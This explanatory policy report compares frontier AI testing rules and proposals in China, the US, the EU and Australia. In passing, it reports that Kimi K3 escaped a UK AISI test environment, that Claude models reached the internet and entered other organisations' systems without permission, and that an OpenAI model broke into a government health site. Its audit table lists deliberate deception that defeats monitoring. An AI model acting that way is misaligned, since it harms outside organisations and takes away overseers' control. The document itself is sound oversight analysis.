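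The rules are less clear for open-weight models. They regulate services, so posting weights for download doesn't obviously require a filing, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights must go through the process. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on another company's model to use one that had already been filed. The draft national standard removed that requirement too.

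This matters more in China than elsewhere because its leading developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release many of their strongest models this way. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Standard, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a UK AISI test environment in August 2026. China's standard includes no test that would have checked for this before release.

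Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026) reports that in October China's Commerce Ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents, because attackers could use them against critical infrastructure. The proposal excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments that come closer to those in the West. They signed through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. The companies promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their safety work and study frontier risks. The commitments carry no penalties. All three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's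 2026 index still failed on risk assessment.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* is the closest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance group, published it in July 2025. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Chinese researchers have thus thought about the same thresholds as their Western counterparts, but companies don't have to adopt the framework.

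Companies have more influence over the compulsory rules. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI all helped to draft GB/T 45654-2025, alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. MiniMax and 01.AI also joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, months after the summit, but did not publish the frameworks for severe risks that those commitments require. The domestic standard understandably got more of their attention, since they need a filing to reach Chinese customers and lost nothing tangible by ignoring the Seoul commitments.

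### New standards and a possible AI law

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously. The Straits Times' longer version of the Reuters article traces the concern to a government-guided safety framework from September 2024, which said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns of automated cyberattacks and says AI is already showing signs of improving itself. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it with companies and research institutes under the CAC's guidance. A foreign ministry spokesman described the framework's contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

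Some of these concerns are now entering policy. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. This could fill part of the gap in GB/T 45654-2025 if it includes tests of what an agent can do when it tries to get around its limits. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that authorities had started building a benchmark for large models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

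On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced broader plans. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* reports that the government will speed up AI legislation and write safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation. Wang said that developers and operators must disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies will get transition periods, and regulators will set up "sandboxes" in individual industries where firms can experiment under looser rules. The government will keep encouraging open AI development until at least 2030.

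Standards for the development stage could cover models that companies use only internally, which the Interim Measures leave out. But Báo Mới's account gives no date for the new rules and doesn't mention capability thresholds or a test that a frontier model would have to pass.

Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) quotes a vice-minister of justice who named comprehensive AI legislation among the year's priorities. Tang's *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1* (2026) reports that the planning agency said again at the end of July that work on an AI law would accelerate. China does not yet have such a law and is relying on narrower rules, including AI provisions added to its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

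Newer proposals also focus on content. etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) describes draft rules from the National Data Administration, reported on 27 November, that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to avoid generating prohibited material or anything contrary to "mainstream values". A company that takes these steps could face less liability if its model still produces such material.

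## Proposals to require testing by law

No American law requires a developer to pass an outside safety test before it releases a frontier model. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI and members of Congress proposed laws that would require some form of outside testing. They disagree most about what should happen when a model does badly.

### Amodei's aviation model

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the United States to regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The essay doesn't specify the amount. If Congress copied California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the law would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

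Testers would assess four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated R&D that could accelerate the other three. Despite the comparison with the FAA, Amodei doesn't insist on a federal testing agency. Private organisations could do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them. Either way, the government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risks unacceptable.

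Amodei wants to limit this power to the four risks and protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he doesn't explain how in the essay. The Fable 5 shutdown began two days after he published it. The shutdown showed why such safeguards matter, and that the government could already stop a model without the law he wanted.

The essay is also unclear about models that a company uses only internally. The power Amodei describes applies to deployment, but loss of control and automated R&D can become dangerous inside a lab months before a launch. He does want developers to protect model weights, test their own security and report incidents promptly, which would help before launch.

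Amodei had previously asked for much less. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including SB 53, that required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview showed what frontier models could do in cybersecurity. He thinks even stricter rules may become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

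### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI published a plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", on 2 June. It would require the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts this with the White House's order of the same week, which gave the National Security Agency the leading role. OpenAI preferred a civilian scientific body, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the order.

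Under OpenAI's plan, the centre would examine a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If the centre missed the deadline because of staff or equipment shortages or "other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

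Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the plan clause by clause in a commentary with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She objects that the requirement binds only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up, and would be weakest when several powerful models arrived at once. She suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it runs late, so that a missed deadline doesn't automatically free the company to launch.

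The objection is largely right about the evaluation. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, and OpenAI alone launched GPT-5.6 and Astra and started rolling out GPT-6.1 between late June and late September. Khan says a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, but she expects the centre to struggle even with that budget, because it would compete with AI companies for the same few experts. The deadline also gives companies little reason to help the centre finish. OpenAI's text doesn't specify when the clock starts or whether it stops if a developer is slow to provide access.

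OpenAI has two partial answers. First, the testing requirement would begin only once the centre had enough expertise and capacity, so Congress could build up the centre beforehand. Second, without a deadline, an understaffed agency could delay a release indefinitely without finding anything wrong. Khan's extension would also prevent this, as long as it had a fixed end.

Other parts of the plan would still apply after a missed deadline. Large developers would need a yearly outside audit, and assessors certified by the centre would periodically check matters such as internal use and the security of model weights. Companies would also have to report serious incidents and would remain liable for severe harm. But Khan points out that liability can't undo a catastrophe, and OpenAI doesn't define "severe".

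Even a fully staffed centre could find a model dangerous and have no way to stop its release. Khan describes the arrangement as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement." That would be better than testing whose results the public never sees, but a company determined to launch could accept the bad publicity.

Khan also asks why OpenAI wants a new industry of private assessors. Certifying private firms makes sense when a government has too many inspections to do itself, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might be quicker to set up, and the companies they assessed wouldn't be paying them.

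Her other main worry is timing. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that first, SB 53 would stop applying years before the centre could do its new job. OpenAI does say that the federal framework should be in place before it displaces state law, but Congress can enact a framework long before anyone knows how to measure loss of control.

Altman made the case for the plan in Washington. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the plan as giving the government the expertise to find problems but no veto. In late July he would not commit to mandatory vetting, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. By September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress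 for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The term "gates" is misleading if it refers to the June plan, under which testing could not block a model's deployment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal in Congress is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam as the other sponsors. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach two days before the bill was introduced, and Houchin said such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors".

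The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
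| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. The licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation (IVO), has the more important job of judging whether that framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. SB 53 leaves this judgment to the company.

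The Commerce Department would license IVOs and check that they were independent of the AI industry. An IVO would report on both internal use and released models at least every six months, sending each report to the department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the response was adequate. The company would have to publish a redacted version of the report.

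IVOs would judge companies by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard allows a very useful model to pose more risk than a less useful one. An IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against the chance of an engineered pandemic, and the bill contains no method for doing so.

Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, likes that the bill sets one public standard and lets competing IVOs improve their methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law, because the methods could change with the models. This flexibility is useful, but each company would choose and pay its own IVO, so an IVO known for leniency might attract more customers. The department could revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, but that threat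 would have to outweigh the incentive to be lenient.

The bill doesn't require a model to pass a test before release. A company must publish its risk assessments by launch, but it could release a new model between two IVO reports. The bill also doesn't directly require a company to make the corrections an IVO recommends. It does require the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and much of the law's strength would depend on those rules.

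The government could stop a model only if the Commerce Secretary found that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. The company could get a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose a model for much longer than Anthropic lost Fable 5 before a judge considered the evidence.

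In return, the Secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the order and send a copy to Congress. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), no federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. This restriction might not have prevented the June shutdown, because an administration could say it was acting to control exports rather than to avert an imminent catastrophe.

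Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continued, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison. These penalties are far heavier than those in SB 53. The bill would also make loss of control over a frontier model a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would be much harder to leave unreported.

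The department could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, which could seriously weaken the bill over time. If dangerous models increasingly fell below the threshold, only Congress could bring them back under the law.

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent assessments, but not the whole bill. The requirement resembles the certified assessments in OpenAI's own plan. OpenAI has since brought in four outside assessors on terms it negotiated, whereas the bill would give an IVO a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed.

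The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the bill could join related bills in a package ready for a December vote.

The sponsors then began to disagree over state laws. The original text stops states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she also wants companies to disclose how much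 AI is helping to build its successors, and to have auditors check this. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Democrats won both chambers in November, which strengthens her position. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other plans in the United States and Australia

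*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes a scale for AI similar to those used in nuclear and biological safety. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets biosafety levels for laboratories. Each category or level comes with required safeguards. Federal agencies would have six months to write the AI scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

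A shared scale would stop each company from deciding for itself what counts as dangerous. But a laboratory can usually identify the pathogen it holds, while the abilities testers find in a model depend on their tools and effort. Six months is also a short time to agree on levels for loss of control, which has no settled test.

The plan would place federal examiners inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. METR already has staff inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, but federal examiners would have the government's authority, like the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The plan doesn't specify whether examiners could stop a release. It would require independent testing before deployment only for AI used in high-risk military and intelligence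 work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

| Proposal | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private organisations | Yes, for four kinds of risk |
| OpenAI | CAISSI | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Only in an emergency |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |

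Two other House proposals would give the government a more direct role. Josh Gottheimer's bill would make reviews by the National Security Agency mandatory. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the act covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing and audits.

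Australia announced its own plan on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a government health site. The intrusion happened in June but became public only in September. A testing law might not have prevented it, but a reporting deadline could have led to earlier disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the intrusion once it had good reason to believe it had lost control of a frontier model. But the report would have gone confidentially to the US Commerce Department, and the bill wouldn't have required OpenAI to notify the government whose site was breached.

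### The case against compulsory testing

Amodei himself gives one of the better arguments against regulating early, which is that regulators often know less than the companies they supervise and a technology's effects are hard to foresee. He replies that the danger from cyberattacks is now plain. That reply is weaker for loss of control, where an official pass on a compulsory test could mean very little. Testers could start with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which they have better methods, and report on loss of control without setting a pass mark.

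Others worry about cost and delay. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of qualified assessors could have the effect of a ban. If three firms could do the assessments and each had a nine-month queue, established companies would wait and new ones would run out of money.

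The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst effects of a shortage of IVOs. Only very large developers need an IVO, and they can release models without its approval, so a queue wouldn't block a launch. The duty also begins up to a year after the department licenses the first IVO with room for a client. But a company that crossed the spending and revenue thresholds later would have only 90 days to find an IVO, and could face daily fines if all of them were busy. Congress could fix this by suspending the fines for a company that had tried in good faith to find one. A shortage would do more damage under Amodei's plan if a model had to wait for its test before release.

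Meta and Nvidia have been the most prominent corporate opponents of a federal role in testing. Their chief executives opposed the White House's draft for a testing body, but neither company appears to have published a detailed case against the FRONTIER Act.

Meta's preference for leaving each company responsible for its own products has some appeal, because a developer knows its own model best and has a reputation to protect. But other people bear much of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI contained its test. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent outside evaluators, so they would need to explain why a legal duty to use them would be harmful. Their best answer would probably be that a company can adjust a voluntary arrangement when it isn't working, while Congress may take years to amend a law.

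Many technology companies object less to federal rules than to having fifty sets of state rules as well. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and most of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of testing a few frontier models.

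## How the frameworks differ in scope and enforcement

China is the only place where a company must, in practice, wait for a regulator to accept its tests before it offers a chatbot to the public. Elsewhere, companies decide when to release their models, although some governments can intervene or punish them afterwards.

| Case and status | Which models | Who tests | When | Standard | After a failure or refusal | Who sees results |
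|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks (in force) | The company's own frontier models | Company, outsiders by invitation | Mostly before release | Company's own | Company decides | Public, with redactions |
| White House commitments, 2023 (voluntary) | New models that beat earlier ones | Company and outside experts | Before major releases | None | No penalty | Public reports |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Models at or beyond the frontier | Company | Before release, and in training "as appropriate" | Company's own | Promise not to deploy, no penalty | Public, with exceptions |
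| White House Accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Frontier models, undefined | Internal team and outside auditor | Training and deployment | Controls work "as intended" | No penalty | Board committee |
| Paris call, 2026 (voluntary) | Advanced models | Independent experts | Not set | Shared framework, not yet written | No penalty | Public repository planned |
| SAFA (planned) | Models above its benchmarks | Undecided | Before release | SAFA's own | Not set out | Not reported |
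| Commerce Department testing agreements (in force, voluntary) | Models that developers share | Commerce Department's testing centre | Before and after release | No pass mark | Advice to the developer | Government and developer |
| Order 14409 framework (in force, voluntary) | Closed models with strong cyber skills | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | Classified benchmark | No penalty in the order | Government, developer "as appropriate" |
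| UK AISI (in force, voluntary) | Models that developers share | UK AISI | Before and after release | No pass mark | Advice to the developer | Public for some models |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated | Company, usually with outsiders under the code | Training, release and after | State of the art, with company's own risk tiers | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | AI Office, sometimes public summaries |
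| California's SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Company | By release, plus internal use | Company's own | Fine for breaking its own framework | Public summaries, some confidential |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Company | By release, plus internal use | Company's own | Fine for breaking its own framework | Public summaries, some confidential |
| China's filing rules (in force) | Public chatbots and image generators | Company, then officials | Before launch | National content standard | No launch until accepted | Regulator, public list of filings |
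| Hassabis's plan (proposed) | Models above benchmark scores | New standards body | Up to 30 days before release | The body's own | Later, exclusion from the US market | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Company, auditor, and a verifier for the largest | By release, then at least every six months for the largest | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Daily fines, emergency suspension | Commerce Department, redacted public reports |
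| Amodei's plan (proposed) | Over an unspecified amount of compute | Government or authorised testers | Before release | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Government can block release | Not specified |
| OpenAI's plan (proposed) | The most capable models | Commerce Department's testing centre | Before release | No pass mark | Company may still release | Public |

China's is the only regime in force with a published numerical pass mark, and that mark applies to content. The American cyber threshold is secret. Elsewhere, companies usually write their own standards, or no standard exists.

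### One release under each regime

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue plans to launch a new model in 30 days, on 4 January 2027. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model is very good at hacking. The company will keep the weights private and sell access in the United States and Europe. It has signed the EU's code of practice but no other pledge or testing agreement. A week before launch, its testers find that the safeguards often fail against attackers, and the company releases the model anyway.

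The model is 30 times over the EU threshold, so the company should already have notified the Commission. Under the code, it must finalise its safety framework by 21 December and send its test report by launch, or up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version. It has also left too little time for the outside evaluators it needs. The code gives 20 business days as an example of an adequate search for evaluators and 20 more for adequate testing, about eight weeks in all. The company could delay the launch, or give the evaluators less time and defend that choice to the AI Office.

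After the bad result, the company may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it has no credible case that they are, the Commission can fine it or ask it to withdraw the model. If the Commission learned of the problem before launch and had initial evidence of a breach, it could also order the company to hold the model back.

In California, the company must follow its published framework and, by launch, release a summary of its risk assessments that includes the bad result. It can skip outside testing unless its framework promises such testing. Launching would break SB 53 only if the framework required the company to hold the model back. Even then, the company might try to loosen its threshold on the day of the bad result, launch, and publish the new version afterward, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) allows 30 days to publish a material change.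 The attorney general could argue that the company must follow the published version until it publishes a new one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect three days before the launch. The company must file an ownership statement with the state, but its other duties are much the same as in California. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the act provides no way to enforce its ban on false statements about a model's catastrophic risk. If the company called the model safe despite the test, California could fine it for that claim, but New York could fine it under the act only if it had also misrepresented how it followed its framework.

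The company may ask federal officials whether its model counts as a covered frontier model and offer them access. Executive Order 14409 places the 30-day review before trusted partners receive the model, so a full review would leave those partners no time with it before the public launch. The company can skip this review, as well as testing by the Commerce Department's centre and UK AISI. None of these testers could stop the launch, but the Commerce Department could send the kind of export-control letter that took Fable 5 offline.

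Taking part in the federal review might complicate the company's duties in California. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The June order allows nondisclosure requirements for government access, so an agreement that includes them could keep some findings out of the California report.

The voluntary pledges would add little. If the company had signed the White House Accord, it would need an outside auditor to review its controls, but the model wouldn't have to pass a test. If it had signed the Seoul commitments and the risk exceeded its own thresholds, it would be breaking its promise but would face no penalty. In China, the company would have to submit a filing before a public launch, but the standard tests wouldn't measure the model's hacking ability.

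The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit for any company that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Such a company wouldn't need a licensed verifier if its revenue were less than $5 billion. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the penalties alongside the U.S. attorney general, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

OpenAI and Amodei published their plans eight days apart, but the plans differ on whether the government could block a release. Khan calls Amodei's position "a sharply different answer." Amodei's plan would let the government stop a launch, while OpenAI's would let the company proceed after publishing the government's findings and explaining its response.

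### What the fines amount to

The EU's maximum fine for this company is 3% of its $2 billion annual revenue, or $60 million. California's is $1 million for each violation, or 0.05% of revenue. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, which would have been 0.5% of this company's revenue.

A fixed fine matters less as a company grows. If revenue rose to $20 billion, the EU maximum would rise to $600 million, while California's would still be $1 million per violation.

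The company would weigh these fines against the cost of delaying the launch. Suppose the new model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue, or about $17 million a month. A one-month delay to fix the safeguards would cost more than California's maximum fine for 16 violations. The delay would cost much less than the maximum EU fine, but the company might not expect the Commission to fine it. If the company thought the chance of a maximum fine was below about 28%, the expected fine would be less than the cost of the delay.

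This leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility of losing the model. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days. At the same rate, a shutdown that long would cost the invented company about $10 million, ten times California's maximum penalty for one violation. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day. If charged in full, they would reach the EU maximum after 60 days and 18% of the company's revenue after a year.

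### How the threshold decides who is covered

Small changes to the same release can move it out of one regime and leave it in another.

| Change | EU AI Act | California and New York | Order 14409 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full duties | Full duties | Eligible if it meets the secret threshold |
| Compute falls to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Full duties | No duties for this model | No change |
| Compute falls to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Basic duties, unless designated | No duties for this model | No change |
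| Revenue falls to $400 million | Full duties | Basic duties, without penalties | No change |
| The model is good at biology but not hacking | Full duties | Full duties | Not covered |
| The company releases the weights | Full duties | Full duties | Reportedly excluded |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether developers can know in advance that a definition will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold meets the first criterion well because developers plan how much compute they will use before training starts. However, outsiders can't easily check that figure, and the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year.

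Revenue is easier to verify but provides no information about the model. California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, so the launch date can change a company's duties. If the invented company had earned only $400 million in 2025, it would have just the basic duties if it launched in California on 31 December 2026, but the full duties if it launched on 4 January 2027, when its 2026 revenue would count. A statement in the release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends the FRONTIER Act's use of AI spending as a way to spare smaller innovators. Spending is more closely related than revenue to what a company is building, but it measures the company's effort and not how dangerous the model is.

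A benchmark score measures ability directly, but the developer doesn't know the score until it has a model to test.

The NSA's secret threshold is harder to game. It's also harder to plan for, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) suggests by contrasting it with the EU's public criteria. The Federation of American Scientists says the executive order also gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. It wants NIST to publish these criteria, which wouldn't require revealing the cyber benchmark.

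### Models used only inside the company

The invented company could have used its model internally for months before setting a launch date, and such use carries risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments.

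China's filing rules don't cover internal use, and the reviews planned by Hassabis and SAFA are tied to release. The Commerce Department's testing centre and UK AISI can examine an internal model only if the developer shares it. OpenAI's plan would have outside assessors check internal use periodically, but the government's test would come before public release. Amodei proposes a power to block a model's deployment. The European Act covers development risks for a model intended for the market, but it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model the company never intends to release.

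California and New York require large developers to send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. That wording doesn't clearly require developers to assess every model they use internally, although a company's framework must explain how it assesses such risks. In California, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, so outsiders can't check how many a company has done, if any.

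The FRONTIER Act would go further by having licensed verifiers examine internal use and letting the Commerce Secretary suspend it in an emergency. The hypothetical company's revenue is too low for it to be required to use a verifier, but it would still have to report catastrophic risks from internal use to the Commerce Department.

### How much each kind of check can establish

A company can follow every testing rule and still learn little if the tests are shallow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

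| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mainly black-box | Abilities that show up in standard tests, glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to elicit, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with grey-box access, internal records and interviews | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
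| 3 | Several years, with white-box access and power to examine anything | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

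Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the most advanced developers soon. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would benefit from demand for deeper audits.

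Most of the arrangements in the table of cases are newer than the paper, so matching them to its levels is approximate. SecureBio's four business days with Astra fell short of the few weeks typical of level 1. METR's team inside Anthropic is closer to level 2 because it has staff contact and internal information over a longer period, but it lacks level 3's authority to examine whatever it wants. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for level 2, but the limits on interviews make it harder to compare policy with practice.

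SB 53 requires no outside audit, so a company can comply without reaching level 1. The European Commission can demand model weights and the access employees have, which could support something near level 3, but it hasn't reported using these powers for a model evaluation. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have a legal right to the records and staff they needed for level 2.

For the hypothetical release, a 30-day review allows time only for level 1, unless the evaluators already know the company well. The evaluators might find no sign of dangerous hacking ability in the launch model while the company uses a stronger version internally. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake "portfolio blindness". The company could also make the findings out of date by connecting the model to a new tool a week after launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and conclusions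 to expire when their assumptions stop being true.

A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost the hypothetical company 0.05% of its revenue, so money isn't a good reason to avoid one. The Commerce Department's testing centre would find it harder to pay, because its entire yearly budget of $10 million would cover only about ten audits.

### The arguments for industry rules and for laws

Companies know more about their models than anyone else and have the staff, computing power and internal records to test them, which is a good reason to involve them in writing tests. It's a weaker reason to leave the judgment to them, since UK AISI has shown that a well-funded government body can find serious problems in frontier models. Governments can also waste the expertise they have. In April, the administration removed the director of the American centre, whom Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and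 xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

Industry rules are also quicker to change than laws. Anthropic and OpenAI can revise a threshold in weeks, while California and the EU have kept compute thresholds that already look dated. But Anthropic used this freedom to drop its broader promise to pause and narrowed a threshold as its models approached it. Laws can also be flexible if they leave the details to a regulator. Chinese officials have changed their filing procedure repeatedly, and the FRONTIER Act would let licensed verifiers update their methods without a new vote in Congress.

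A company has money at stake when it judges its own model, which is the first argument for testing laws, but a law doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. SB 53 lets each company set its own standard, while METR criticises Anthropic's evidence under a voluntary agreement. Brundage and colleagues suggest private auditors supervised by a nonprofit, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would use private expertise without letting auditors answer only to the companies that pay them.

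Equal treatment is a better argument for a law. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories published no framework for severe risks, and companies that don't join a pledge make no commitments under it. Under the White House Accord, every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, which is close to the position Meta already held. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or testing method, so a good report at one company may mean less than at another.

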